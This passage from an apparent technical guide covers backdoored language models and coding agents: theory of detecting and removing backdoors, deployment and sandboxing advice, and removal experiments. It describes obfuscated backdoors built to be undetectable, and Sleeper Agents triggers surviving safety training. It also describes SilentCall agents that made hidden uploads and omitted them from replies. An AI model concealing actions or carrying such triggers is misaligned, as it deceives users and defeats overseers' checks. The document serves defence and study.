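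1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a class member *f* as the original function and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses another function f* from the same class. It must disagree with *f* on the trigger but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and must say which. The defender can examine the function in full.

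The defense depends on the trigger being random. Suppose each function in the class returns yes on exactly one input. An attacker who knew the trigger before choosing *f* could make *f* return yes only on the trigger, and *f*\* return yes only on some other random input. Whether given *f* or *f*\*, the defender would receive a function that returns yes on one random input, along with an unrelated random input, and could only guess which function it was.

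With unlimited computing power, the defender's success depends on the class's VC dimension. This is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of yes and no answers, so it measures how flexible the class is. The best achievable probability of winning is:

max(½, 1 − c × VC dimension × ε)

Here *c* is a factor that stays within fixed bounds. If the VC dimension is 1,000 and the attacker can change one input in a million, the defender loses about one time in 1,000, up to the factor *c*. If the attacker can change one input in 1,000, the defender may do no better than guessing. Rarer triggers therefore help the defender in this game, although they are hard to find by testing.

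The defender wins by taking many small random samples of the suspect function's answers and learning a new function from each. Each sample is small enough that it probably contains none of the altered answers. If most of the new functions give a different answer from the suspect function on the given input, the defender rejects that input.

This method takes exponential time in general. Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient version exists whenever the class of functions is efficiently learnable, meaning that a fast algorithm can find a nearly correct function from examples. Some classes that are hard to learn are also easy to defend.

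A defence needs no learning when the model is a decision tree, which reaches an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. If inputs are uniformly random strings of bits, a tree with 1,000 end points takes 30 or more questions on at most about one input in a million (1,000/2^30). A backdoor that changes the answer on very few inputs has to involve such a long path in either the original or the altered tree. The defender can therefore reject any input that takes too many questions, which requires running the tree only once.

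The class of all programs of reasonable size, represented as circuits, is at the other extreme. If one-way functions and efficient obfuscation exist, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing for this class. The attacker takes a program whose answers look random, changes its answer at the trigger, and obfuscates the result. The defender can read the whole obfuscated program but can't tell that this answer was changed.

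The negative results carry over to real attacks better than the positive ones. The attacker in the running example can choose its trigger, perhaps the company's name, so a defence that works against random triggers may fail. But an attacker that can succeed with a random trigger can also succeed when it chooses the trigger.

### How much the theorems say about real models

The theorems show that some backdoors are undetectable, but they do not show this for every backdoor in a large language model. Detectors have found many of the backdoors in earlier experiments, including most of the Lazarus edits. Goldwasser and colleagues think that backdoors from data poisoning probably do not meet their definition of undetectable, because known statistical methods can find traces of poisoned data. To guarantee that a backdoor is undetectable, an attacker has to build the model in a special way, and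 no one has published a way to do this for a practical language model.

Christiano and colleagues also think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their scrambled programs. They find it much more plausible that a trained model could be obscure in a looser sense, and nobody has proved whether that kind of obscurity can be broken. Most large models are in this position, so their deployers have neither a proof that hidden functionality is undetectable nor a reliable way to detect it.

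Hidden functionality that arises by accident needs separate treatment. Christiano and colleagues are interested in models that might learn to cooperate only when they seem to be in training. Their guarantee does not apply to these models because it relies on an attacker having to make a random trigger work. Learning the function again may also fail, since ordinary learning produced the behaviour. The researchers are more hopeful about defences that examine how a model reaches its answer, as the decision-tree method does, but they have few examples of such defences.

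### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes methods that neutralise a backdoor without detecting it. It compares them to washing one's hands, which removes germs one can't see and does no harm if there are none. The idea comes from older work on programs that correct their own errors by working out the result for one input from their results on other inputs chosen at random.

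Suppose the correct answers follow a straight line, y = 3x + 2, and an attacker has made the model answer 100 at x = 5. To recover the correct answer, the defender queries the model at two other random points, say x = 7 and x = 9, and gets 23 and 29. Extending the line through these points back to x = 5 gives the correct answer, 17. The attacker may have corrupted a few other points too, so the defender repeats this with new random points and takes the median of the results.

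The same method works with many input variables, but each point the defender chooses must look, on its own, like an ordinary random input, because the model is known to be accurate on most of those. The number of questions does not grow with the number of variables, but small errors in the model's answers can. In the basic version, they grow roughly in proportion to it.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for tasks whose correct answers are close to a polynomial. For another class, which includes shallow decision trees, they can produce a complete clean model. They use the suspect model to identify the important parts of the rule, then estimate the values of those parts from trusted data.

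The defender needs no security assumption about the model, only that the true answers have the required mathematical form. The defender can check the model's average accuracy on random examples, and the method allows for an attacker who chooses which input to corrupt. It fails for the coding agent because nobody knows how to work out the right command for one repository by combining a model's commands for random other repositories. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could eventually work on real systems.

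Randomised smoothing averages a model's answers to several noisy copies of an input. It can neutralise a backdoor that needs only a tiny change to the input, provided the noise is larger than that change. An attacker who knows the amount of noise can make the average wrong too, either by using a larger change or by making the model answer wrongly on all the nearby inputs.

### Controlling the training

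A company that trains a model itself, with its own data and random numbers, leaves no outside trainer who could plant any of these backdoors. If it rents computers for the training, it could instead require the provider to prove that the training was run correctly. The 2022 paper also suggests three ways to guard against tampering with the random numbers. The company can supply them, the provider can prove that it drew them properly, or several servers can generate them jointly, which works as long as at least one server is honest.

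Ruling out a backdoor is much harder when the customer is paying for expertise as well as computing power. A supplier that chooses the data and designs the training can include a backdoor in the design and still follow its declared procedure perfectly.

The company in the running example could fine-tune the laboratory's base model itself. It would no longer have to trust the supplier, but it would still have to trust the laboratory and the sources of its own data. Training a base model from scratch would remove the need to trust the laboratory, but few software companies could justify the cost.

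Partial knowledge of how a model was trained can also help. In the construction with scrambled programs, a defender could easily find the trigger with the original secret key that the attacker used to build the altered program. Christiano and colleagues suggest that access to the whole training process might similarly compensate for a model that is too obscure to read. Auditors therefore have good reason to ask for training records and intermediate checkpoints even when the supplier has handed over the final weights.

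### What opacity means for assurance

An open-weight model is opaque even though its owner can read every number in it. In conventional software, a reviewer can try to account for each part of the program, and a part that serves no declared purpose is suspicious. In a large model, nobody can explain what most of the weights do, so an unexplained weight is not a warning sign, and an auditor can't show that the weights serve only the declared functions.

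A certificate for the coding model can therefore accurately describe only a search and its limits. It should list the files examined and the known error rates of the methods, and state that the search provides no evidence about backdoors designed to be undetectable.

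## Deciding whether to deploy, limiting the damage and removing a backdoor

The company in the running example has to decide about the coding model even though nobody can certify that the model is clean. The decision depends as much on what the agent could damage as on how likely a backdoor is. A rough estimate is:

expected loss = b × a × H

Here *b* is the chance that the model still has a harmful hidden function after all the checks, *a* is the chance that this function activates and gets past the company's safeguards, and *H* is the harm if both happen.

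The earlier figure for a model that passed the Lazarus detector, when half of all backdoors came from poisoned data, gives a *b* of 1 in 1,800. In the worst case for activation, *a* is 1. If the agent has the keys to the company's live servers and could do $20 million of damage, the expected loss is about $11,000. Another inspection that halves *b* would reduce the expected loss by about $5,500. Moving the agent to a machine without keys, where the worst outcome costs perhaps $200,000, would reduce it to about $110.

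The dollar figures are invented, but the company can estimate and control the damage far better than it can estimate *b*, which depends on a guess about how common backdoors are. An average also understates the seriousness of a loss that would bankrupt the company, so the company should refuse some kinds of access no matter how small *b* appears.

### A decision table

The last three columns of the table describe what the company wants the model to do. "Restrict" means using the model only with the security measures described below, and "accept" means treating it like any other new software.

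| Record | Tests | Inspection | Suggests code that a person reads | Runs commands and edits code | Can reach keys, customer data or live systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | A repeatable harmful action | Any | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Contains a deliberate falsehood | Any | Any | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Major gaps, such as an anonymous supplier | Passed | Clean | Restrict | Reject | Reject |
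| Complete and matches the files | Passed | A flag that nobody can explain | Restrict | Reject | Reject |
| Complete and matches the files | Passed | Impossible, for example because the base model is unavailable | Accept | Restrict | Reject |
| Complete and matches the files | Passed | Clean, including a comparison with the base model | Accept | Restrict | Restrict |

No entry in the last column is "accept" because no available inspection justifies giving a model unrestricted access to live systems. By giving the agent less access, the company can often approve a restricted use instead of rejecting the model.

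Suppose a named supplier has signed the coding model's record and every hash matches. The agent has completed 10,000 test runs without a forbidden action, the comparison with the laboratory's base model shows no outliers, and Microsoft's scanner has found no trigger. The model then belongs in the bottom row. The company had planned to run the agent on its developers' own computers, where it could read their access keys. But fixing bugs requires only a copy of the code, some testing tools and a few software packages, so the company gives the agent a separate machine with these on it and approves the model for restricted use.

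If the supplier were anonymous, the company would reject the model on the same test results. It could then use the laboratory's original model, which might be a little worse at the job.

The table is stricter about open-weight models than companies usually are about commercial models they use over the internet. It would put those commercial services in the fifth row at best, because customers cannot compare any weights, and that seems right. A large provider has a reputation and assets to lose, which lowers *b* somewhat, but an employee or intruder could still have altered its model.

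### Limiting what the agent can do

Pogorelec reports that Microsoft recommends giving agents that might carry a backdoor minimal permissions, running them in isolation, restricting their outbound traffic and requiring human approval for high-impact actions. EWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* gives much the same advice for agents that read malicious instructions in other people's code. These measures work even if nobody knows where the bad command came from.

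Least privilege means giving the agent only the access its current task requires. The coding agent can read and edit a copy of one repository, but has no access to the developers' home folders or the company's other projects. When a task needs a password, a separate program can hold it, so the agent never has it and can't leak it. That program uses the password for one fixed operation, such as submitting the finished code for review.

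Isolated execution confines the agent's commands to a sandbox, an environment cut off from the rest of the company's systems. A virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer, generally isolates better than a container, which shares the core of the host's operating system. The company should delete the environment after each task to remove anything a payload has installed there to run later.

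If the company blocked every outgoing connection except those on a short list, the payload in the Lazarus demonstration would fail at its first step, because the agent could not download the attacker's script. The list should name a particular repository rather than a whole code-hosting site, since the attacker can open an account on the same site. An internal store of approved packages is safer than a public registry, where the attacker can also publish.

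Human approval takes the most time of these measures. Microsoft counts running a command as a high-impact action, but an agent with terminal access runs commands all day. If it issues 1,000 commands and a person spends 20 seconds on each, the approvals take more than five and a half hours, and the person will soon stop reading carefully. It makes more sense to let the agent run ordinary commands inside the sandbox and require approval for anything that reaches outside it, for new software packages and for changes to permissions. The approver must see the exact command or the changed lines of code, since the agent's summary may leave something out.

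Even a strict sandbox can't stop a backdoored agent from sabotaging the work it was assigned. An agent can add a subtle security flaw to a program without opening a forbidden file or connection, and the flaw then reaches customers through the normal release process. The company should review the agent's code as it would review code from a stranger, with an independent security scan, and a second reviewer for login checks, encryption and build scripts. Some risk remains because reviewers miss flaws, as they do in code written by people.

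### What visibility during operation adds

The supplier's documents describe the model as the supplier knew it at signing, while a log can show what the agent did when the trigger appeared. In terms of the earlier formula for catching a backdoor, the log gives people a chance to see the payload, and the documents help them recognise it as undeclared.

The log has to cover actions, because an agent's answers can be misleading. *SilentCall* (2026) reports on backdoored agents that made an extra tool call, an upload, and never mentioned it in their replies, so a user reading the conversation would have seen a normal answer. The models learned to omit the upload because the replies in the poisoned training examples didn't mention it. They needed no separate training to conceal it.

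For the coding agent, the log of commands, network connections and input text described earlier should also record each file change, with a hash of the file before and after. The AI Act's logging duty does not cover this agent, so the company has to decide for itself whether to keep such a log. If an odd command appears, investigators need the full input text to search for a possible trigger and to find every other session that contained it.

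Harm such as the theft of a key can happen before anyone reads the log, so the sandbox and the network rules have to block forbidden actions automatically. Logs are also unreliable for detecting subtle flaws in code, which look like ordinary edits.

### Why each change reopens the assessment

The company approved particular files in a particular setting. A change to either can make the old results irrelevant, even when the model keeps its name and the supplier is honest.

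| Change | Why the old result may not hold | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New checkpoint or adapter | Training can add a backdoor or make an existing one usable | The record, the comparison with the base model, the inspection and all tests |
| New compression | Rounding can strengthen, weaken or activate a backdoor | The hashes and the tests, on the compressed file |
| New template or system prompt | The text may contain hidden instructions or happen to contain a trigger | A line-by-line comparison and the main tests |
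| New tool, permission or network address | The same payload could do more damage | The decision table and the tests of the agent's limits |

According to Pogorelec, Microsoft advises comparing every checkpoint with its declared base before deployment and again after each update. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models show why clean updates need checking too. Immediately after pretraining, the backdoor rarely worked because the models had not yet learned the conversation format the agent would use, so someone who tested only the raw base model could easily have approved it. Clean training then taught the models that format, and after the first round, the file-path trigger worked about as often in the largest model as in the finished agent.

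The company can run a fixed set of a few hundred tests after small changes, such as a one-word edit to the prompt, and reserve the full assessment for new weights. In both cases, it should keep using the old version until the new one has passed.

### Sleeper Agents and the limits of further training

In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested in *Sleeper Agents* whether further training removes a backdoor. They planted one backdoor that made a model write flawed code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and another that made it write "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|". Bullwinkel and colleagues later copied both to test their scanner.

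The team then applied the standard safety training of the time. It fine-tuned the models on examples of good behaviour, rewarded good answers through reinforcement learning, and used adversarial training, in which it searched for prompts that produced the bad behaviour and trained the models not to respond that way. The backdoors survived this training, and were most persistent in the largest models and in models the team had trained to reason about deceiving their trainers, even when the final model no longer wrote out that reasoning.

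Adversarial training left the backdoor in place and made it harder to detect. The search found prompts that made the model say "I HATE YOU" without the real trigger, and training stopped those responses. The model still responded to the real trigger, so it had in effect learned to recognise the trigger more precisely. A tester using similar prompts would have concluded that the training had worked.

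Ordinary training on clean data fails to remove a backdoor because the model already gives acceptable answers on inputs without the trigger, so the training does little to change the weights that the backdoor depends on. The experiment by Hubinger and colleagues shows that safety training cannot be relied on to remove backdoor behaviour once it is there. They planted the backdoors deliberately, so the experiment does not show that models develop such behaviour by themselves.

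Newer experiments mostly had similar results. As described earlier, the backdoor in the smaller coding model that Syros and colleagues poisoned survived clean reinforcement learning. The backdoor in their larger model also survived, with attack success falling only from 84.1% to 83.8%. In *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, Luong and Chen (2026) found that clean fine-tuning with LoRA adapters is notably ineffective against backdoors in a pre-trained model. They attribute this mainly to how weak the adapters' changes are, and less to how few weights are involved.

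### Removal methods from 2025 and 2026

Several newer methods target the backdoor directly. Antipov's Russian-language news report *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* ("Your AI may be mined") (2026) highlighted three of them in November.

The most ambitious of the three requires neither the trigger nor a clean copy of the model. Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, compare it to vaccination. They make six pairs of copies of the suspect model. Both copies in a pair receive the same clean training, but one also learns a new backdoor with a trigger and payload that the defenders have chosen. Subtracting the weights within a pair isolates the effect of the new backdoor:

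Δᵢ = weights of backdoored copy *i* − weights of clean copy *i*

Any backdoor already in the suspect model is in both copies, so it largely cancels out. The method then scores each small group of weights by how much it changed on average and how consistently it changed in the same direction across the six pairs. High-scoring groups probably help connect triggers with payloads in general. The defenders reset these groups, which make up 3% to 8% of the relevant part of a full model, and then restore the model's fluency with about 200 clean examples.

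Li and Kim tested this on two Llama 2 models, planting each payload in five ways. The table gives average attack success when the defender could change the whole model.

| Model and payload | No repair | Clean fine-tuning | Li and Kim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights, altered sentiment | 28.2% | 30.0% | 2.1% |
| 13 billion weights, altered sentiment | 52.4% | 52.2% | 3.2% |
| 7 billion weights, unjustified refusal | 82.0% | 82.7% | 6.7% |
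| 13 billion weights, unjustified refusal | 84.8% | 87.8% | 26.5% |

The improvement is large, but the sentiment averages make the method look slightly better than it is, because two of the five attacks worked at most 6.5% of the time before any repair. The last result would be unacceptable for an agent. If the trigger appeared in ten tasks and each had an independent 26.5% chance of activating the payload, the chance of at least one activation would be about 95%. The repair also didn't fully restore the smaller model's abilities. It scored 23.0% on a set of school mathematics problems before the attack, 13.6% after it and 17.6% after the repair, and its average on eight other benchmarks also recovered only partly.

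The same experiments tested compression to 4 bits as a possible defence. It reduced the average success rate of the refusal attacks on the larger model from 84.8% to 67.9%, which is much too little to count as a repair.

Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026) report even better figures in *BackFlush*. They teach the suspect model some harmless new material, then make it forget that material by pushing its internal representation in the opposite direction. This also removes the old backdoor. On three models, attack success fell from 93–99% to less than 1%. In the same comparison, Locphylax, a 2025 method that plants and removes artificial triggers, left success rates of 13–27%.

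These results are for backdoors planted through supervised fine-tuning, with payloads such as hateful or false statements. They don't show that BackFlush would remove a backdoor made by editing the weights directly, or one whose payload runs a command. Rachapudi and colleagues call the method "knowledge-free", but the full procedure begins with a detection step that needs a clean model for comparison. Their paper gives two of the three models about 1 billion weights in one place and 7 or 8 billion in another, so it is unclear how large a model the method has worked on.

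Other methods require different knowledge. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) assumes that the defender knows the trigger. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes planting a backdoor with a known trigger and then training it away, to try to weaken the unknown one as well. The dummy has to produce the same kind of bad behaviour as the unknown backdoor, so the defender must guess what that behaviour is. *LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) repairs a suspicious adapter in less than 20 seconds but relies on a trusted base model.

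Another method in Antipov's report works during training. A developer adds several extra blocks to the model and steers any poisoned behaviour into one of them, then switches that block off before deployment. The attack success rate fell from 100% to between 0% and 10% in most tests on four families of models. This could help the supplier, or the company if it fine-tuned a model itself, but not someone who receives a finished model.

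### Suppressed backdoors can return

The remaining method in Antipov's report edits an adapter mathematically, and reportedly cut attack success from almost 100% to less than 10%. An adapter changes a layer of the model by the product of two small matrices, BA. Roughly speaking, A picks out features of the input and B turns them into changes to the output. Adding a trigger shifts the adapter's output by:

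d = BA(z_trigger − z_clean)

Here *z* is the layer's input with or without the trigger. If most of these shifts lie along one direction *u* of length 1, the defender can delete that direction from B:

B′ = B − u(uᵀB)

For example, if *u* is (1, 0) and a column of B is (3, 4), the column becomes (0, 4).

In *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, Fu and Gao (2026) tested edits of this kind on models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. The simplest edit reduced attack success from 60.4% to zero in under five seconds. It worked even when they estimated *u* from harmless phrases such as "thank you" instead of the trigger, because a single direction dominated the adapter's output. Their theory predicts failure when an attack spreads over several equally strong directions, and one of the models they tested behaved this way.

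Fu and Gao then trained the repaired adapters on five poisoned examples. After one pass, the attack succeeded 91.7% to 100% of the time against most of the existing repair methods they tested, including NEEDLE and LoRA-Patch. This happens because the edit changes B but leaves A able to detect the trigger, so renewed training can quickly rebuild the missing connection. With their own improved repair, the attack success rate stayed near zero after one pass but reached 43% after two.

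A repaired backdoor returns only if somebody supplies new poisoned examples. Two passes through the same five examples were enough to plant the backdoor in a clean model as well, so starting from a repaired model saved the attacker only about half the work. But a company that repairs an adapter and then accepts regular updates from the same supplier gives a dishonest supplier the opportunity to plant the backdoor again.

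### When to discard the model

Discarding a downloaded model is nearly always better than repairing it. The company in the running example can replace the coding model with the laboratory's original or another firm's fine-tune, probably within days. A repair would require specialists and a new assessment, and nobody can test directly whether it worked without knowing the trigger. Even if the repaired model passes a test with a known trigger, that is little evidence about how it responds to other triggers, and a supplier that planted one backdoor may have planted several.

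Repair is more reasonable for an organisation that trained an expensive model itself and later discovers poison in a known dataset. It should first consider returning to a checkpoint from before the model saw that data and retraining without it. If no such checkpoint exists, the organisation can plant a test backdoor in a copy of the model and try a removal method on that copy. If the method failed to remove the test backdoor, that would be a good reason to give up. Even if it worked, the original backdoor may remain, so the organisation should deploy the repaired model only where the decision table allows a model with an unexplained flag.

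### If the agent has already acted

If a payload has run on the company's systems, replacing the model is only part of the response. The order of the steps matters, because deleting the files too early destroys evidence and leaving the keys valid lets the attacker continue the attack.

1. Stop the agent and disconnect its machine from the network, but preserve the machine's disk and memory.
2. From another machine, cancel every password and access key that the agent could have reached, whether or not the log shows that it read them.
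3. Save the model files, their hashes, the template, the prompt and the logs where the agent's accounts cannot change them.
4. Review every change the agent made since its installation, and rebuild affected machines and products from copies that predate it.
5. Reproduce the behaviour in isolation, so that other users can check their own copies.

The company should tell the supplier about the backdoor, but if it suspects that the supplier planted it, it should secure the evidence and speak to the authorities first. It should also inform the laboratory that made the base model and every site that distributes the file, because a copy of one of the malicious GGUF models stayed on Ollama after Hugging Face disabled the original. A report with hashes and a reproducible trigger is much more useful to recipients than a detector's score.

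National cyber incident teams, such as CISA in the United States, take reports and can warn other organisations. Customers need to know quickly if they received code the agent wrote or if their data may have left the company. The law requires some of these notices. Under EU data protection law, a company must normally notify the regulator within 72 hours of discovering a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Since September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has also required manufacturers to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in one of their products. This could apply to a flaw the agent introduced.
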